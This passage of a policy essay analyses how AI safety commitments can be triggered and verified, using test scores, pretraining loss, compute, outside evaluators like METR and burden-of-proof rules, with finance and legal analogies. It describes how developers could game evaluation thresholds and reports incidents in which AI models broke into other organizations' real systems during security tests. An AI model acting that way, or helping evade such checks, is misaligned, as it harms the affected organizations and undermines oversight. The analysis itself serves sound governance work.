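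The bonds also paid nothing for an Ebola outbreak that killed more than 2,000 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo from 2018 to 2020, because few people died outside the country. GlobalCapital's *World Bank pandemic bond should be the prototype, not the end* attributes the delay in 2020 to the complexity of the conditions but defends the general idea. The Center for Global Development's *A Good Idea Executed Badly* urged the bank not to renew this insurance, and the bank did not renew it.

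The poorest countries received almost twice the $107.2 million that donors had paid in premiums, but the payout was slow. Each condition made a false alarm less likely but could also delay the trigger. An AI developer that required a high test score, a large training run and a reported incident before it paused would have the same problem.

### Aiming just below the line

Developers might try to avoid a trigger, which isn't a risk with hurricanes. Under Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it.

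Suppose a developer has promised to delay any model that solves at least 160 of the 200 tasks in a public hacking test. Its new model solves 172. The developer notices that 15 of those tasks involve an old file format that real attackers rarely need, so it removes material about the format from the training data. The retrained model solves 157 tasks, and the developer releases it on time. The developer has reported every score accurately, but the model is almost as dangerous as before. The trigger should instead encourage developers to remove skills that attackers do need. Doing that might also have lowered the score to 157, so outsiders could not tell from the published score which kind of skill the developer had removed.

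A score can be a poor trigger even if nobody games it. METR's "time horizon" is the length of software task that a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide partly because the model could already do nearly everything in the test. If a developer had committed to pause at 24 hours, this result would not have settled whether the model had reached that threshold.

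Equal steps on the time-horizon scale also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for them than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A trigger based on how fast the horizon grows could therefore fire because models had reached an easier part of the scale.

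METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Staff opinion is less objective than an automatic check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure. A trigger based on test scores will need new tests every year or two, and a developer that chooses those tests regains much of the discretion the trigger was supposed to remove.

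### A limit on prediction error

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a trigger that would be harder to outgrow. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Researchers measure its errors on text it has not seen as "loss" or "log-perplexity". Lower is better, and a model that gave every correct piece a 50 percent chance would score 0.69 on the usual scale. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published this figure for OpenAI's models and argued that developers should use it to set shared safety standards. They would agree not to go below a certain loss until they had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70.

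The measure did show the recent acceleration. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's figure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterward. A developer would take eleven months to cross Pachocki's range at the old pace and less than seven weeks at the new one.

But a limit on loss leaves out the later stages of training, which have produced some of the largest gains. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Such a limit would not have detected the arrival of models that reason at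 length before answering.

Comparing companies is also difficult because each divides text into pieces differently. If two models make the same total error of 700 on a document, but one company splits it into 1,000 pieces and the other into 1,250, their average errors per piece are 0.70 and 0.56. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, warned that a limit not adjusted for this difference would make Anthropic's models look much closer to the limit than OpenAI's. OpenAI staff replied that the adjustment was easy, which seems right, though everyone would have to agree on it and on the test documents.

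*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) shows how a developer could cheat. A model that assigned zero probability to the letter Z would have an infinitely bad score but could still be extremely capable. More subtly, a developer whose model scored 0.68 when the minimum allowed was 0.70 could raise the average to 0.71 by worsening the model's score by 3 on one in every hundred pieces of text. To notice this, auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to see whether its hidden abilities came back.

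Larsen and colleagues are more worried that researchers would keep finding better training methods while the limit was in force. AI could then advance very quickly if a company left the agreement or someone stole the methods. They still support the proposal, because a limit on a number is harder to game than a promise to write a good safety argument, and a third party could amend the rule as problems appeared. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but thinks a complete system would have to make up for the weaknesses of loss as a limit.

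### Measuring research inside a company

Anthropic had proposed other measures in September, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. They cover how much of the research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Some of these would be much easier for an outsider to audit than others.

The share of research done by AI is the measure closest to the danger that Anthropic's research threshold addresses, but it is hard to define. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Yet when Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic thinks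 the eightfold and fourfold figures both overstate the gain in productivity. An auditor could count lines of code from the company's records, but that wouldn't show who had the ideas. If a trigger depended on AI's share, a developer could also lower that share on paper by having people approve decisions that AI had in effect made.

Oversight of agents is somewhat easier to audit. An evaluator could check what proportion of agents' actions the company logs, or plant some bad actions and see how many the company's reviewers catch. The second test is much more informative, because a company can log everything and read very little of it. But it requires access to the company's systems, and the result depends on how well the planted actions are disguised.

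Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. This is probably true of a developer's total compute, since chip makers, cloud companies and electricity suppliers all hold records that the developer can't easily alter. How the developer divides its compute is harder to verify. A company that had promised to spend 20 percent on safety could relabel as safety work an experiment that made its models both safer and more capable, and an auditor would have to understand the experiment to dispute the label.

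Anthropic plans to let embedded evaluators from several organizations monitor these measures. They could make the figures much more trustworthy, but the public might still have to trust the evaluators without seeing the evidence, as it did when Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Amodei now wants legislation to include speed limits that would prevent AI from taking over its own development entirely. Total compute is the only one of Anthropic's three measures on which a government could enforce a limit largely from other companies' records. But if compute were the only thing limited, developers could still speed up by using it more efficiently.

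### When to prefer the crude trigger

The earlier model of a biased developer gives a rough test. Take the policy that requires weak safeguards for models with a danger below 0.5 and strong ones above it, and let a public measurement decide instead of the developer. Suppose the measurement puts a share e of models on the wrong side of the line, whatever their danger. Compared with an honest reading, each mistake adds 0.25 to the loss on average. A developer with bias b that reads the trigger in its own favor adds b²/2. The measurement is therefore better if

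e < 2b²

With a bias of 0.2, it can be wrong about up to 8 percent of models. With a bias of 0.4, it can be wrong about up to 32 percent, although requiring medium safeguards for every model would be better once it is wrong about more than a quarter.

Mistakes about models close to the threshold do less harm. A measurement that misclassified only the models between 0.4 and 0.6, but all of them, would be wrong a fifth of the time and still be better than relying on a developer with a bias of 0.2. Gaming tends to produce worse mistakes, because a developer will try hardest to avoid the trigger for the models it most wants to release, which may be the most capable.

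The case for a crude trigger, such as compute or a public score, is fairly weak for hacking, because an outside body with access can get better evidence by having the model attack a hardened network. The case is stronger for biology, where even a large laboratory trial could not establish how much models helped novices. Requiring strong filters on every model above a certain amount of compute would cover some harmless models. But Anthropic found the burden of such filters reasonable, and nobody would have to decide what "significantly help" means.

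Crude triggers are much less suited to imposing a long pause. A false alarm would be very expensive, and the developer would have a strong reason to stay just below the threshold. Compute, dates and scores work better as triggers for less expensive duties, such as outside testing, that can show whether a pause is necessary.

A developer shouldn't be able to treat the fact that a trigger hasn't fired as proof of safety. The World Bank's pandemic scheme had a fallback for outbreaks that didn't meet the conditions of its bonds. When the bonds paid nothing for Ebola, a separate fund provided $61.4 million for two outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of Congo, because the committee that controlled it could act without waiting for those conditions to be met.

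## Triggers that keep judgment but limit the developer's freedom

The World Bank's fallback fund relied on a committee's judgment. AI triggers also need judgment, because no test score measures "significant help" with a weapon, but the developer usually makes that judgment itself. A commitment with a vague trigger can still limit the developer's freedom in at least four ways. It can give the decision to someone else, make the developer prove that the danger is absent, start with a mild consequence, or require an outside check whenever the developer wants to skip a precaution.

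This example, with invented figures, shows how these designs differ. Developers have promised to delay any model that can significantly help a novice make a biological weapon while they install stronger filters. Each delay lasts three months. The developer loses 10 units from a delay and 18 if someone shows that it misread a trigger. Over several years the industry produces 20 models. Tests show that 10 are harmless and 2 are dangerous. The other 8 are in the grey zone, and 2 of those are in fact dangerous, although nobody can tell which. If developers interpret the trigger themselves, outsiders can hope for at most 2 delays, and a developer that expects little scrutiny may not admit that its model meets the trigger even when tests show it is dangerous.

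### Letting someone else decide

An outside body doesn't bear the cost of the delay, so that cost shouldn't affect how it reads the evidence, but it does need to see the evidence. METR, the most experienced reviewer of Anthropic's risk assessments, got much better terms during autumn 2026.

| Arrangement | What METR could use | What Anthropic could block |
|---|---|---|
| Review of misalignment risk, 20 October | The internal Risk Report | Publication of the review, or any passage in it |
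| Reviews of automated research, 5 November | The private Risk Report, internal data and staff interviews | Any non-public information |
| Embedded team, announced 15 October | Company equipment, workspace and internal tools | Certain sensitive findings |

The older terms applied to the October review because Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed to it before Anthropic announced the embedded team. Anthropic's feedback led to only minor changes. In November, METR published a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers knew roughly what was missing but still couldn't judge it.

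The six embedded METR employees have nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic can still require some redactions, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

Review can help even before the reviewer has read anything. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into other organizations' real systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff assembling transcripts for METR in August noticed a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million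 transcripts and found no others as serious. Having to give METR its records led Anthropic to discover the gap, though it might have found it anyway.

None of these arrangements lets METR decide whether a trigger has occurred. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. A bank supervisor can usually order a bank to change its practices, or have the regulator do so, while METR can only publish its opinion. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, pointing out that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers who have close personal relationships with its employees, but it defines these as family ties, romantic relationships and shared homes, so it allows ordinary friendships.

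Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company set up to represent the public's interests, has more formal power. It can demand an outside review of any Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. In 2023, Anthropic planned for the trustees to eventually choose a majority of the board, which would give them indirect power over the chief executive. It also said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Under the July 2026 policy, the Trust normally receives a Risk Report only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. The Trust can object, but the policy doesn't let it overrule their determination.

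Without such a request, a review is required only after Anthropic itself concludes that a model crosses its research threshold, so outsiders who want to examine a denial depend on the Trust or on the company's goodwill. Anthropic does not always cooperate with outside reviewers. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September the company declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing.

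A British parliamentary committee had no more success when it asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's November assessment. On 4 December, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused, giving the same reason as for the redactions. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that a reason not to publish the material did not justify withholding it from a committee that would read it in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. Byrne is right, because Anthropic had already shown the material to METR and so evidently believed that some outsiders could keep it secret.

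### When the outside decision ends up in court

An outside decider with real power would be more useful, but also more controversial. The Swiss bank Credit Suisse had sold bonds that would become worthless in either of two situations. The first was a measurable fall in the bank's capital ratio below a set level, typically 7 percent. The second, a "viability event", required judgment. It would occur if the Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, decided that the bank would fail without a write-off, or if the bank needed exceptional public support to avoid insolvency.

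The measurable trigger never fired. Credit Suisse reported a ratio of about 14 percent at the end of 2022, and less than three months later the bank was collapsing because customers were withdrawing money. On 19 March 2023, while the government was arranging a takeover by the rival bank UBS, FINMA ordered Credit Suisse to write off about 16 billion francs of the bonds. FINMA treated government-backed emergency loans as the exceptional support mentioned in the contract. Shareholders received about 3 billion francs, although they normally lose everything before bondholders lose anything.

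Thousands of bondholders challenged the order, and in October 2025 the Swiss Federal Administrative Court ruled it unlawful. The judges found that no viability event had occurred, because the bank still met its capital requirements and the loans had supplied cash rather than capital. They also rejected FINMA's other legal basis, an emergency decree. FINMA and UBS appealed.

FINMA's discretion let it act over a weekend in a crisis that the capital ratio had not reflected. But FINMA also wanted the rescue to succeed, and wiping out the bonds made the takeover easier. A government body that could halt an AI model might also have other aims, such as helping a domestic company or punishing one that had refused a military contract. A developer that lost billions would probably sue, as the bondholders did. If a court took two and a half years to rule, a three-month delay would be long over, so the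 outside decision would in practice be final. For a pause of several years, the contract or statute should specify in much more detail what evidence the decider needs and who pays if the decision is wrong.

Courts can also decide for themselves whether a vague trigger has been met. Merger contracts usually let the buyer withdraw if the target company suffers a "material adverse change", but they rarely define how large a change is material. In April 2017, Fresenius, a German healthcare group, agreed to buy the American drug maker Akorn for about $4.3 billion. Akorn's profits then collapsed, and anonymous letter writers told Fresenius that Akorn's laboratories had serious data problems. Fresenius investigated, using its right to information under the merger contract. It withdrew from the deal in April 2018, and Akorn sued to force it to complete the purchase.

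In *Akorn v. Fresenius* (2018), the Delaware Court of Chancery heard five days of evidence, with internal documents and dozens of depositions. It found that Akorn's yearly earnings before interest, tax and similar charges had fallen by 55 percent, that the decline was likely to last, and that its causes were mostly specific to Akorn. It also estimated that the data problems would reduce the company's value by about $900 million, or 21 percent. Either the decline or the data problems were serious enough to let Fresenius leave the deal. This was the first time a Delaware court had released a buyer on these grounds, and the state's supreme court upheld the decision in December.

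Akorn knew far more about its laboratories than Fresenius did, much as a developer knows more about its models than outsiders do. The judge could still apply the vague clause because both sides had to produce their files and answer questions under oath. The ruling came about five months after the lawsuit was filed, which is slow for a decision about releasing a model but fast enough for one about a long pause.

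However, Fresenius had billions of dollars at stake and a contractual right to investigate, while the public has neither under a voluntary safety policy. The judge could also compare Akorn's earnings from one year to the next. A developer's files might similarly help settle a dispute about hacking, but they would help less with one about biology, where the developer may not know the answer either.

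### Making the developer prove safety

Reversing the burden of proof makes inconclusive evidence count against the developer, because the precaution applies unless the developer shows that the danger is absent. In the example, developers would then have to delay all 8 grey-zone models as well as the 2 that tests have shown to be dangerous. Uncertainty would no longer help a developer that wants to release quickly.

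This also gives developers a reason to run better tests. Suppose a laboratory trial could identify the harmless models in the grey zone. Three quarters of grey-zone models are harmless, so the trial would save a developer 7.5 on average, and the developer would pay 5 for it. Under the usual burden, it could release a grey-zone model anyway, so the trial could only hurt the developer. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom described a similar effect in separate papers in 1981. If sellers can prove the quality of their goods and buyers assume the worst about anything unproved, sellers of good products will offer proof, and buyers will take silence as a sign of a bad product.

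The drawback is false alarms. Six of the 8 grey-zone models are harmless, and delaying them costs 60. Delaying all 8 costs 80 and stops 2 dangerous releases, so the rule is worthwhile if the filters prevent more than 40 units of harm for each dangerous model. More generally, if a grey-zone model has a chance p of being dangerous and the precaution costs K, the harm prevented per dangerous model, H, has to satisfy

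p × H > K

A biological catastrophe would easily meet this condition when the precaution is a three-month delay. If the precaution is a pause costing 1,000, H has to exceed 4,000, and meeting the condition depends much more on whether p is really a quarter.

American drug regulation shows that false alarms can do harm. Since 1962, companies have had to prove that a new drug works before they can sell it. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the market each year had fallen by more than half, and blamed the law for nearly all of the decline. Other researchers think that companies were also running out of easy discoveries. Some of the missing drugs would have been useless, and the law was meant to keep those off the market, but patients presumably also lost some good ones.

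Anthropic's original policy relied on tests specified in advance, which the board would approve. A new version in October 2024 instead required an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough from each danger threshold. Anthropic explained that preset tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. The change increased Anthropic's burden of proof but gave the company more freedom over how to meet it.

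The reversed burden had mixed results. It led Anthropic to add protections to Claude Opus 4 without first establishing that the model was dangerous. But the company also concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the research threshold, partly because of a staff survey that METR (2026) later found to be weak evidence. A developer that judges its own proof can evade a reversed burden by accepting weak evidence of safety, much as it can evade an ordinary burden by demanding overwhelming evidence of danger. Outsiders would at least find the first kind of evasion easier to criticize, because the developer has to present an argument they can attack.

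The grey zone may also never end. If no affordable test can show that advanced models are harmless, the reversed burden of proof turns a conditional promise into a permanent requirement. That may be acceptable for filters, but a developer facing a permanent pause would probably rewrite its policy.

### Starting with a mild consequence

A developer that loses little by declaring that a trigger has been met has less reason to misread it. A policy can therefore require disclosure first, then outside testing, and a delay only if the evidence gets worse. Anthropic tried something similar in 2024 with its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive without human help. Reaching the threshold had automatically required stronger safeguards, but Anthropic changed it to a "checkpoint" that would instead prompt more tests and faster preparation. The company had by then decided that this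 ability did not justify the stronger safeguards, so the change made the promise less demanding as well as more graduated.

In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic suggests that it may be sensible to add "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" for automated research, with milder versions of the same safeguards, but it had not added any by then. It has since adopted a small precaution outside the policy. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on improving future models. Amodei called this an experiment and said the period might grow. Somebody still has to judge whether a model advances the frontier, but Anthropic would gain only two weeks by wrongly deciding that one doesn't.

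At the same time, Anthropic postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve alignment and protect the weights. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress. The two-week rule is easier for an evaluator to check, because its end doesn't depend on whether the company is satisfied.

Less obviously, graded consequences can lead a developer that looks ahead to hide a danger. Suppose a developer knows that its model is dangerous. If it stays silent, the chance of exposure is 0.1 and its expected loss is 1.8. If it discloses the danger, it loses only 1 at first, but the disclosure attracts scrutiny that raises the chance of exposure at the next step to 0.6. The expected penalty for refusing to delay is then 10.8, so the developer would accept the delay and lose another 10. A developer that foresees this total loss of 11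 would rather stay silent.

The first step, disclosure and outside testing, works better if it starts without a declaration from the developer, for instance on a set date or at a set amount of training compute. The loss from a false alarm would be only about 1, and the resulting evidence would make it harder for the developer to avoid the later steps.

A policy can also be called graded when it has only several mild steps and no stronger ones after them. Anthropic's November declaration about its research threshold came close to this. Disclosure is a useful first step when regulators or customers can respond to it, or when the developer's own policy sets out a response. Otherwise, the developer has disclosed a danger but nobody is required to reduce it.

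### Checking only when the developer wants an exception

Checking every claim is expensive, and many claims don't need it. In 1979 the economist Robert Townsend worked out which ones do, using the case of an investor who puts money into a business whose profits only the owner can see. The investor can pay an accountant to examine the books. If the owner could pay the investor less just by reporting a bad year, the owner would report one every year. In Townsend's solution, the owner pays a fixed sum, and the accountant examines the books only if the owner claims to be unable to pay it. The investor then collects according to what the books show. Ordinary debt and bankruptcy work roughly this way. The owner gains nothing by falsely claiming a bad year, so the investor has to pay for an accountant only after real ones.

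An AI developer benefits from claiming that its model is below the threshold, so that is the claim that needs checking. Anthropic's policy instead makes outside review compulsory after the company has admitted to crossing the threshold. The most capable models do deserve the most scrutiny, but this arrangement gives a developer another reason to deny that its model is dangerous, since doing so avoids the compulsory review.

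The redaction rule in the same policy is closer to Townsend's idea. For a highly capable model, Anthropic may withhold information that readers need to assess its conclusions only if it lets an outside reviewer see nearly everything. Either of the two executives, the board or the Trust can decide that a report is redacted heavily enough for this rule to apply.

Marina Halac and Pierre Yared extended this approach in *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification* (2020). They consider someone who knows more than the rule-maker and is biased in a known direction. If checks are cheap enough, the best rule lets this person act freely up to a limit and requires a check to go beyond it. After the check, the person gets whatever the facts justify. An example is a limit on government borrowing with an exception for proven emergencies.

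When the limit applies to safeguards, it is a floor. In the earlier example of a developer with a bias of 0.2, the best floor without checks left an average loss of 0.029. Suppose that a check reveals a model's true danger and adds 0.01 to the loss. The best floor is then 0.9, which would be far too strict without checks. A developer whose model has a danger of 0.6 would like safeguards of 0.4. It would rather accept a check and install 0.6 than avoid the check and install 0.9, so it asks for one. The average loss falls to about 0.009, including what the checks add. But 9 models in 10 go through a check, so if each check adds more than about 0.033, the ordinary floor is better.

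Random checks can reduce the cost of verification, as Townsend recognized. If a developer gains 10 by falsely denying a danger and loses 40 if caught, checking one denial in four at random is enough to remove the expected gain.

Under this design, the developers in the example have to delay every model unless they ask for a check and the check clears it. A check lowers their payoff by 2 and a delay lowers it by 10, so they ask for checks on the 10 clearly harmless models but not on the 2 they know are dangerous. For a grey-zone model, a developer asks if it sees more than a 20 percent chance that the check will clear the model. A developer that doesn't ask therefore reveals that it expects the model to fail.

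METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic's research took about 28 weeks of one person's work, by Bot Mutiny's figures. If that is roughly typical, twenty such checks a year would occupy about a dozen people. Employing them would cost little compared with delaying a leading model, although a dozen people with the right skills may not yet be available. EconoTimes cites Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, as saying that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

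Halac and Yared assume that a check reveals the truth. That is nearly true of checks for hacking, but in biology even a large laboratory trial left the main question open. When a check can't settle whether a model is dangerous, the policy needs a rule for which side an inconclusive result counts against.

### The same promise under each design

The table applies each design to the promise to delay models that could help a novice make a biological weapon.

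| Design | Who decides | What outsiders can check | Cost of a false alarm | Room for a biased reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary promise | The developer | Whether it announced a delay | 10, but rare | Wide |
| Outside decider | A regulator, court or evaluator | The ruling, and as much of the evidence as the decider may publish | 10 whenever the decider is too cautious | Little for the developer, though the decider may have its own aims |
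| Reversed burden of proof | The developer | Whether its published evidence rules the danger out | 10 for each harmless grey-zone model, or 60 in all | Moderate, because the developer can accept weak proof |
| Graded consequences | The developer, at each step | Whether it made the disclosure and allowed the tests | About 1 at the first step, 10 at the last | Little at the first step, wide at the last |
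| Selective checks | An outside checker, when the developer wants to skip the delay | Whether every model released without a delay passed a check | 2 if the check clears the model; 10 to 12 if it can't | Little if the check is conclusive |

Combining the designs can also add protection. With a reversed burden alone, honest developers delay 10 models at a total cost of 100. If they must also get an outside check before skipping a delay, they spend another 20 on the 10 models that are clearly harmless. The check protects the public from a developer that falsely claims to have proved its model safe. The extra 20 is worth spending if even one such claim among the 20 models would have led to the release of a dangerous model.

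For the 8 grey-zone models, the checker adds very little, because it can't tell which are dangerous either. The reversed burden of proof delays them until stronger filters are ready. Without that rule, an outside decision-maker could see every file at the company and still have no grounds for delaying any of the 8. In biology, a policy's default therefore matters more than the reviewer's access. Access probably matters more in hacking, because a check there can produce an answer.
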